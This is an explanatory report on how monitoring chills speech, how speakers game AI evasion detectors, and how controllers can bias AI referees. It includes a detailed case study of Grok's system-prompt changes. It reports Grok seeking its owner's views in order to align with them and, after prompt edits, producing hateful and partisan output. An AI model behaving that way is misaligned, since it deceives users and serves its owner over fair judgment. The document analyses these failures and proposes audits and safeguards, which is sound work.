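Chilling effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe what people would otherwise have said. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, instead measured what people read. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. Penney collected 32 months of traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", and fitted one trend to the months before the revelations and another to the months after. The jump between the two trends estimates the immediate effect of the revelations.

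The article on Hamas distorted the results because wars in Gaza twice sent its traffic soaring. The table leaves it out.

| Wikipedia articles | Immediate drop in views |
|---|---:|
| 47 related to terrorism | Just under 25% |
| The 30 of these most likely to raise privacy concerns | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies and similar subjects | 19% |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

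After subtracting the general decline, about 10 percentage points of the drop for the 47 articles remain. The drop for security agencies was only slightly smaller than the drop for the 30 sensitive articles, and it was not statistically significant. The contrast became clearer (7 per cent against 25) when Penney corrected for the fact that each month's traffic tends to resemble the previous month's.

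The evidence of a lasting effect is weaker. The trend went from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000 when the Hamas article was excluded, but showed no statistically significant change when it was included.

This is reasonable evidence that monitoring can deter lawful behaviour, but the readers' situation was very different from that of people being checked by an evasion detector. The readers weren't speaking to anyone, and they had a security agency to fear rather than a flag on a vague reply.

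An experiment by the journalism researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff comes closer because it asked people about expressing opinions. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* explains that it builds on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people are less likely to state a view publicly if they think most others disagree. In January 2015, Stoycheff showed 121 of 255 American adults, chosen at random, reminders that the NSA monitors people's online activities. All 255 then read an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State and rated how likely they would be to comment on it, share it, like it or post about the subject themselves.

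The surveillance reminders alone made no detectable difference. People became less willing to speak only if they had seen the reminders, thought they were in the minority and believed such surveillance was justified. This pattern depends on a combination of three factors in a small sample, and on what people said they would do. Stoycheff also showed the reminders before asking whether surveillance was justified, which could have influenced the answers. If the finding holds, though, people who approve of being monitored can still censor themselves, so public support for a detector wouldn't rule out a chilling effect.

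### Software or a human judge

*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared people's reactions to monitoring by an algorithm with their reactions to monitoring by a person. In two of the four experiments, students met in groups on Zoom to think up themes for a theme park. They believed that either a research assistant or an AI system was judging their work. After three minutes, every group got a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on attractions for the park.

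| | AI monitor | Human monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ideas per person, first Zoom experiment (157 students) | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Ideas per person, second Zoom experiment (117 students) | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Students who criticised the monitoring, first experiment | 31% | 7% |
| Students who criticised the monitoring, second experiment | 12% | 0% |

Since every group got the same criticism whatever it had produced, the experiments partly show how people react to a false alarm. One student objected that the AI system "wasn't that accurate" because they had been trying to write a lot. Schlund and Zitek had no unmonitored group, so the results don't show whether monitoring reduced the number of ideas. It is also easier to stop thinking up rides than to stop defending a claim that people are waiting to hear about.

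Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found in five experiments that people accepted tracking more readily when it involved only technology, because they worried less about negative judgement. Some people react similarly when software interviews them. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants said it was easier to open up when they didn't feel that anyone was watching or judging them. However, some participants gave shallower answers without a human listener.

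The purpose of the monitoring may explain much of the conflict. In Schlund and Zitek's last experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person when the monitoring was for evaluation, but not when it was meant to help them improve. An evasion detector could serve either purpose, depending on whether only the councillor sees its flags or the council publishes them as a league table.

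### Meetings and classrooms

AI note-takers give people a practical reason to be careful about what they say at work. Fortune (2026) describes assistants that stay in online meetings after their owners leave, record the remaining employees' gossip and email the transcript to the whole team. Losing some of that speech may do no harm, but people can't easily tell in advance which frank remarks will cause trouble.

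The same article reports a more hopeful result from Read AI, which makes such an assistant, and the researcher Rebecca Hinds. In recorded meetings, ordinary employees spoke nearly as much as managers, and women participated 9 per cent more than men. But speaking time doesn't show whether people were candid, and the company has an interest in a favourable result.

Workers may also hold back because they fear being replaced. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 American workers a video about AI at work. One version explained that employers can train these systems on workplace recordings. Among workers who had useful information in private messages or AI prompts, those who saw this version were about 6 per cent less willing to share it with their employer. These were stated intentions, and the workers were worried about losing bargaining power rather than being judged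 unfairly. Still, an evasion detector that stores meetings as training data would give them the same reason to keep quiet.

In the most direct account of everyday speech, *I, Robot?* (2025), an author who communicates through a speech aid logged their conversations for seven months to personalise an AI system. Within two weeks, they noticed themselves avoiding words, phrases and tones they would normally use. Nobody was grading the conversations, so being recorded was enough to change how this person spoke. This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

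Speaking through an AI system can also leave people feeling less safe. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups with senior and junior members. Juniors rated their psychological safety 3.17 on average when the AI system expressed their dissent for them, compared with 4.25 without it. Seniors admitted ignoring the messages because they came from an AI. The system didn't judge anyone's arguments, but an assistant that raises a resident's unanswered question for them could cause similar problems.

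Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, had more success with private feedback. Their AI agent, Emily, worked as follows:

1. After a meeting, Emily asked each person privately how it had gone and drafted feedback for the others. It sent nothing without that person's approval.
2. Before the next meeting, it gave people the feedback without naming the sender and asked them to set a goal.
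3. It then asked them to recall a time when they had failed to meet that goal. Noticing the gap between their values and their behaviour was supposed to motivate them to change.

Anonymous feedback made speaking times more balanced in a lab study with 28 people. Ten people at a consulting firm then tried it in real meetings and mostly used it to reflect on their own behaviour. They couldn't judge how credible the feedback was without knowing who had sent it, and they didn't want to disrupt the firm's hierarchy. Because the feedback came from colleagues, the study doesn't show how people respond to being judged by a machine. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) tested an earlier AI co-host, which led people to rate their meetings more highly but didn't change how they behaved, so satisfaction surveys alone wouldn't show a council whether such a tool changes behaviour.

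Reports of self-censorship in education concern exams rather than discussions. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who tries to "become like a mannequin" so that anti-cheating software won't misread natural movements. A student who feared being flagged for evasion might similarly stick to safe, complete sentences and stop thinking aloud, but students' behavior during exams doesn't establish this.

### When clear rules bring people in

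Rules can also encourage speech, because many people stay out of online discussions for fear of harassment. J. Nathan Matias tested this on a Reddit science forum with 13 million subscribers. For a month in 2016, some of 2,190 discussions carried a message listing what moderators would remove, including jokes, abuse and off-topic comments, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The message also said 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion.

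Without the message, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5 per cent chance of complying with the rules. The message raised that chance by 8.4 percentage points and increased newcomers' participation by 70 per cent on average. If 100 newcomers would have posted one comment each without the message, about 170 would do so with it. Acceptable comments would rise from about 53 to 104, but unacceptable ones would also rise, from about 47 to 66, so moderators would have more to remove.

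Moderators enforced the rules whether or not the message appeared, so the experiment measured the effect of announcing them. This is a good reason for a council that already uses a detector to publish its criteria. But "no abuse" is easier to understand and follow than "no evasion", and it protects newcomers from other people, while a rule against evasion might make newcomers worry about their own replies.

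Later experiments found less benefit from general appeals to civility. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, assigned 520 Americans to six private Reddit communities for four weeks. In two of the communities, they reminded people to be civil and turned on Reddit's filters. This did not make participation more equal or comments less toxic, but there was little toxicity to reduce, and two communities are a small sample. People who never commented were more likely to see the discussions as toxic and disrespectful, so hostility may still have kept them out.

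*Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) tested seven messages on 4,081 people in a simulated newsfeed. None significantly reduced engagement with harmful posts, but messages about what other people do increased engagement with relatively harmless posts.

Unlike a general plea for good behaviour, Matias's message told newcomers exactly what moderators would remove. That may be why it worked, although the forums and participants also differed. A council could apply the idea by announcing, "You may say that you don't know. We flag a reply only if it leaves out what the question asked for without saying so."

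### How a politician learns to pass

Speakers who can't avoid questions have more reason to game the detector than to fall silent. For example, a transport minister might know that the Eastbrook railway line won't open this year, while a reporter asks every week whether it will.

In the first week, the minister says, "We're working day and night for the people of Eastbrook." The detector flags the reply because it doesn't mention an opening.

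A week later, the minister tries, "Yes, let me answer that directly. This is a crucial year for the Eastbrook line, and passengers will get the railway they deserve." The minister begins with "yes" and repeats words from the question, but doesn't say when the line will open. A detector that treats a direct tone as a direct answer would not flag this reply.

The controller now requires a date, so the minister, who knows the published plan is outdated, says, "The published plan gives an opening date of 12 December." The answer is true and contains a date, so it passes again. It does more harm than the original vague answer because listeners now believe the line will open in December.

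The minister could also stop reading progress reports and say, "I haven't seen a revised date." A detector that accepts an honest "I don't know" would accept this too. The exemption is worth keeping because it protects people who really don't know, but it also rewards officials who avoid finding out.

Private warnings make gaming the detector easier because they let speakers test their wording. If each new version of an evasive reply has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 83 per cent. The ConvoWizard user who reworded a reply until the orange warning disappeared was doing something similar, perhaps with better intentions.

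People may also game a system because they think it misjudges them. In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) draw on three rounds of surveys with 435 people in Europe who do paid tasks online. They argue that workers' decisions to comply with monitoring, alter it or resist it depend partly on "decontextualization", the separation of behaviour from its context. This suggests that an evasion detector that used context better could give honest speakers less reason to game it, though not a minister who wants to avoid a question.

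To catch speakers who game the detector, the council could ask readers who haven't seen the detector's verdicts to answer the original question from a sample of replies. These readers couldn't tell from the minister's second reply whether the line will open this year. The third would lead them to a confident wrong answer, so someone also has to compare the replies with what happens later.

### Design choices that reduce silence

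Private flags are the best-supported way to make monitoring less threatening. Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people accept tracking more readily when they experience it as feedback, and Schlund and Zitek's call-centre experiment fits that view. Participants, who only imagined the job, rated their intention to quit at 5.2 out of 7 when an algorithm evaluated them and 4.3 when it helped them improve. However, private flags remove the public penalty that is supposed to deter evasion.

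Deleting the record may also help. In *AutoMeet* (2025), a pilot study in automotive engineering, most of the 41 people who answered would agree to have meetings recorded if the company deleted the recordings after processing and used them for nothing else. Four people said that recording inhibits open discussion. The pilot did not test whether people spoke more freely when recordings were deleted. An expert quoted in the trade publication Reworked thinks a note-taker becomes surveillance when recording is "default, invisible, searchable and tied to performance judgment". A council could avoid all four conditions.

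Consent means little if people who refuse lose their jobs or their place in the discussion. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 75 per cent of American firms said they collected data on workers through monitoring, and 90 per cent of those firms said workers couldn't opt out. A council could let residents submit questions and replies without the detector and give those submissions the same consideration.

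Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This would rule out a tool that detected nervousness in an employee's voice, but not one that only compared a written reply with the question. According to KEYT, under California law nobody on a call is presumed to have consented to being recorded until someone asks them. That rule protects people from secret recording but doesn't limit how software may judge them once they agree.

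American courts have been reluctant to treat self-censorship as an injury in itself. Penney describes *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to army surveillance because the people suing had shown no specific harm beyond feeling deterred. Someone who stayed silent because a public body was using a detector could face the same difficulty in court.

A right to contest flags would address the fear that software can't understand context, but none of these experiments tested one. Contesting a flag would need to be quick, since a shopkeeper who has to fill in a form to clear a false one may decide not to speak next time. The right also conflicts with deleting the record, because nobody can review a flag without the question and the reply. The council could keep both until the deadline for a challenge has passed, then delete them along with the flag.

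## Who controls the detector

The councillor in the Alder Street exchange belongs to the council that would run the detector, so the council has an interest in the results. A party, platform or government with its own detector would too. Whoever controls a detector can influence its results in at least six ways, and the table shows how a council could use each one to spare its own officials.

| Lever | How the council could use it |
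|---|---|
| Rules | Count any reply on the right topic as an answer, which clears turn 3 |
| Labels | Recruit labellers who support the ruling party and tend to miss its dodges |
| Instructions to the model | Tell the model to assume that officials speak in good faith |
| Threshold | Flag residents at a score of 0.5 but officials only at 0.9 |
| Whose speech is scanned | Check residents' comments but not council meetings |
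| Display | Warn officials privately and flag residents publicly |

Slanted rules, labels and instructions can produce wrong verdicts, which an outsider may notice by reading the flagged replies. Choices about which arguments to check and how to display the results are harder to audit, because a controller can misuse them even when every published flag is correct.

### Correct flags that mislead

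Suppose two camps each give 1,000 replies during a campaign and each evade 100 times.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evasive replies | 100 | 100 |
| Flags shown to readers | 80 | 40 |
| Flags that are correct | 80 | 40 |
| Evasions among the replies without a visible flag | 20 of 920 | 60 of 960 |

Precision is 100 per cent for both camps, so nobody who answered a question has a flag. Readers see 80 evasions from camp A and 40 from camp B, and conclude that camp A is twice as evasive. But the controller may have caught 80 evasions from each camp and hidden half of camp B's, or the detector may have lower recall for camp B, and readers would see the same flags in either case.

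To find the problem, an auditor would have to read replies that have no visible flag. In random samples of 500 such replies from each camp, about 11 from camp A and about 31 from camp B would be evasive. Checking the published flags would not reveal the problem, and neither would publishing the number of replies scanned, if the detector scanned all 2,000.

Community Notes has a one-sided display rule, though X didn't design it to favour a party. Contributors can write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but X never shows those notes beneath posts. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied what this rule leaves out by collecting 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, to check a post. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4 per cent true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts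 that users had questioned.

Whoever controls an evasion detector that marks only dodges can protect an ally by leaving the ally's dodges unmarked. If the detector had to mark every reply as either "answered" or "not answered", the controller would have to leave a visible blank or publish a false "answered", which anyone could check by comparing the reply with the question.

### Grok as a public referee

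Grok is the best-documented case of a company's AI system refereeing public arguments. Users tag it in a thread, and it replies there publicly. It judges claims on request and doesn't look for evasion, but its maker has most of the levers listed in the table. The company was called xAI during the events of 2025 and calls itself SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026).

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X. In about 18 per cent of the requests, users asked Grok to verify something, and in 12.5 per cent they asked it to take part in a debate, for instance by saying who was right. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected more than a million posts and found that users often treat Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in political disputes. When one user asked which of three Nigerian presidential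 candidates was the most competent and credible, Grok chose Peter Obi.

Bobek and colleagues found that each of Grok's replies typically reaches a small audience, and in Migliarini and colleagues' data they drew 37.5 per cent fewer responses than human replies in the same threads. This limited attention may be part of the appeal. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compared 50 corrections made through Grok with 50 that people made themselves. People attacked the corrector personally in 72 per cent of the human cases and in none of the Grok cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that people can avoid some abuse by making corrections through Grok.

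Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers on 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 per cent). Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link, so readers often had little to check. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes missed manipulated images and sometimes correctly cited professional fact-checkers.

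Users, not xAI, choose most of what Grok checks. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found in *@Grok Is This True?* that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request checks on Republicans' posts.

#### The changes of 2025

The company controls the model mainly through the system prompt, written instructions that the model receives with every request. According to PolitiFact, users discovered in February 2025 that someone had altered Grok so that it wouldn't name Elon Musk, xAI's owner, when asked who spreads misinformation.

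On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. It also promised to stop employees from changing prompts without review and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

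In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Another update went live late on 7 July and remained active for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes how the company apologised, removed the code it blamed and published a new prompt.

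xAI blamed old instructions that the update had accidentally restored. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes them. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. An instruction about tone can therefore ruin a referee, because it makes the verdict depend on who is already talking.

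Another bias arose without a written instruction. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model searched for the views of Musk or xAI to align with them. Willison reports that xAI admitted this and added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis instead.

The New York Times tested the instructions by putting 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but named the left under a July one. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. This is strong evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can change an AI referee's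 verdicts within days.

The prompt doesn't fully control a model's answers. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. Americans who compared the major models released by late summer 2025 rated Grok the most left-wing, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. An owner's politics are therefore a poor guide to how a model will answer.

#### What happened in 2026

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American election races. It used the developers' interface, allowed web searches and told the models not to hedge. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the counts.

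| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers requested | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Share of those choices for the model's preferred party | 92% Republican | 97% Democratic |

Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the consumer apps refused the same question, and that OpenAI objected that the test doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Recommending a candidate is also very different from checking whether a reply answers a question, so the percentages are weak evidence of how either model would judge Alder Street.

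In the follow-up test, with web search off and the candidates' names supplied, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. The test changed two things at once, but it suggests that Grok's choices depended heavily on what it found online. Choosing which sources a detector may consult is therefore a seventh way to control it. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also found, in some of the Grok requests, extra instructions that users couldn't see.

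### How far a controller could change minds

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

A model's slant does not necessarily persuade its users. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. Models instructed to argue one side moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with models given no such instructions. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, although many of them had measurable political leanings. Researchers at the University of Washington also found that both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the slant of a deliberately biased chatbot.

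Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

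These experiments measured opinions about policies and candidates, whereas a detector mainly affects what people think of a speaker. Nobody has tested whether months of selective flags would damage one side's reputation. Unlike a passing remark in a chat, a flag is an open accusation, often with a reason attached. The study of deceptive explanations described earlier found that a misleading reason changes beliefs more than a wrong label alone. A controller who wanted to mislead people would therefore probably do better with a few well-explained flags than with a slight bias in everything.

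#### Warnings of bias work against fair systems too

Telling people that an AI assistant is biased reduces its influence on them. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on some question, such as whether rent control is beneficial. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. All participants then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was told to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

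Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 per cent (margin of error 16 to 40). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 per cent. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote more to the chatbot and argued back more, and afterwards they trusted AI chatbots less in general.

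The warning didn't have to be accurate to work. Democrats read that ChatGPT favoured Republican sources, and Republicans read that it favoured Democratic ones. Both groups became harder to persuade of something that most economists accept, and the effect did not differ significantly between them. A politician who is often correctly flagged could use the same tactic by calling the detector partisan.

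Politicians already make such accusations about AI. In December 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of pushing their politics through their products. In the opinion piece *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) complains that Vance left out Musk, whose company has done just that. Readers can't tell from an accusation alone whether a detector is biased, so they need some way to check.

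### Safeguards

Publishing a detector's rules and thresholds lets outsiders see what it is supposed to do. Few companies publish such rules for their chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems.

Grok's history also shows how publication can fail. xAI blamed the July episode on the line about offending people, but Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line does not appear in the prompts the company had published until then. He recommends software that automatically publishes each new prompt when the company starts using it. In September 2026, the last update to the prompts on SpaceXAI's GitHub page was dated November 2025. An outsider couldn't tell whether the instructions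 had stayed the same for ten months or the public copy was out of date. Each flag from a council's detector could include the version of the rules that produced it.

Outside audits can test what the rules do in practice. The New York Times could rerun old versions of Grok partly because xAI had published its prompts, so audits work best alongside published rules. Indicator, a publication about online deception, runs a public dashboard of the posts that attract the most requests for Grok's verdict, with the median reply to each. Auditors must test the product people use, because other versions can behave differently. Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok available to developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and the consumer apps refused the question in Convovo's test. An audit also has to swap the speakers' parties and check replies that were not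 flagged. If it checks only flagged replies, it will miss the kind of selection that made camp A look worse.

Auditors, including governments, can be selective. The New Republic criticises a statement by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, on slanted AI answers. The statement mentions xAI once, in a footnote, and its only example of a company that might be tempted to slant answers is Anthropic. Governments can also decide what counts as neutral. A US order on "woke AI" requires "ideological neutrality" of models that federal agencies buy, but Brookings notes that the order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. An independent auditor chosen by both camps would be harder for one side to control than one appointed by whoever is in power.

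With a user-run tool, each reader chooses the model, the rules, the threshold and whose speech to scan. The council doesn't store the flags, so it can't hide them. The company that trained the model still influences the verdicts, though less if readers can switch models easily. The main weakness is that a reader can scan only opponents. That reader will collect a long list of correct flags but form the same false impression as the readers who saw 80 and 40. A tool could reduce this problem by scanning everyone in a debate by default.

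Competing detectors make individual errors easier to spot. Suppose two detectors each catch 80 of 100 evasions and wrongly flag 90 of 900 straight replies. If their mistakes were independent and a flag appeared only when both agreed, readers would see 64 correct flags and 9 false ones, so the share of flags that were correct would rise from 47 to 88 per cent. Real models learn from similar text and share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity, another AI system on X, agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts both had rated. On 13.6 per cent, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false, which at least gives readers a reason to look more closely.

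That benefit disappears if each side consults only its own assistant. Requests to Grok came disproportionately from Republicans and requests to Perplexity from Democrats. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, telling participants that a fact-check came from Grok made their responses split along party lines, but telling them it came from Perplexity did not. Conservative social media companies have also built their own chatbots, such as Gab AI and Truth Search. Showing competing verdicts side by side would help more than letting readers pick one.

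Requiring agreement across political camps, as Community Notes does, protects better against false accusations than against selective ones. Suppose a detector correctly flags all 100 evasions by each camp, but readers see a flag only if the speaker's own side accepts it. If camp A's supporters accept 80 and camp B's accept 40, camp A again looks twice as evasive, this time because its supporters accepted flags more honestly. The council should therefore also publish how many proposed flags each side rejected.

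Such agreement is also slow to reach, and people may turn to a faster system. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok gave about thirty answers for every post that had a visible note. Indicator reports a study by Zhou and Hou in which requests for notes, new notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch. If Grok caused that fall, a system controlled by one company has partly replaced one that required agreement from both sides.

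Appeals can correct false flags, but only if somebody reads them. xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model, in October 2025 and let users suggest edits. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that the site stopped reviewing these suggestions in April 2026 without an announcement. A council could guard against this by setting a deadline for each appeal, publishing how many it receives and upholds, and removing any flag it fails to review in time. People should also be able to appeal against missing flags. Otherwise the councillor could contest a flag on turn 3, but the resident couldn't contest its absence.
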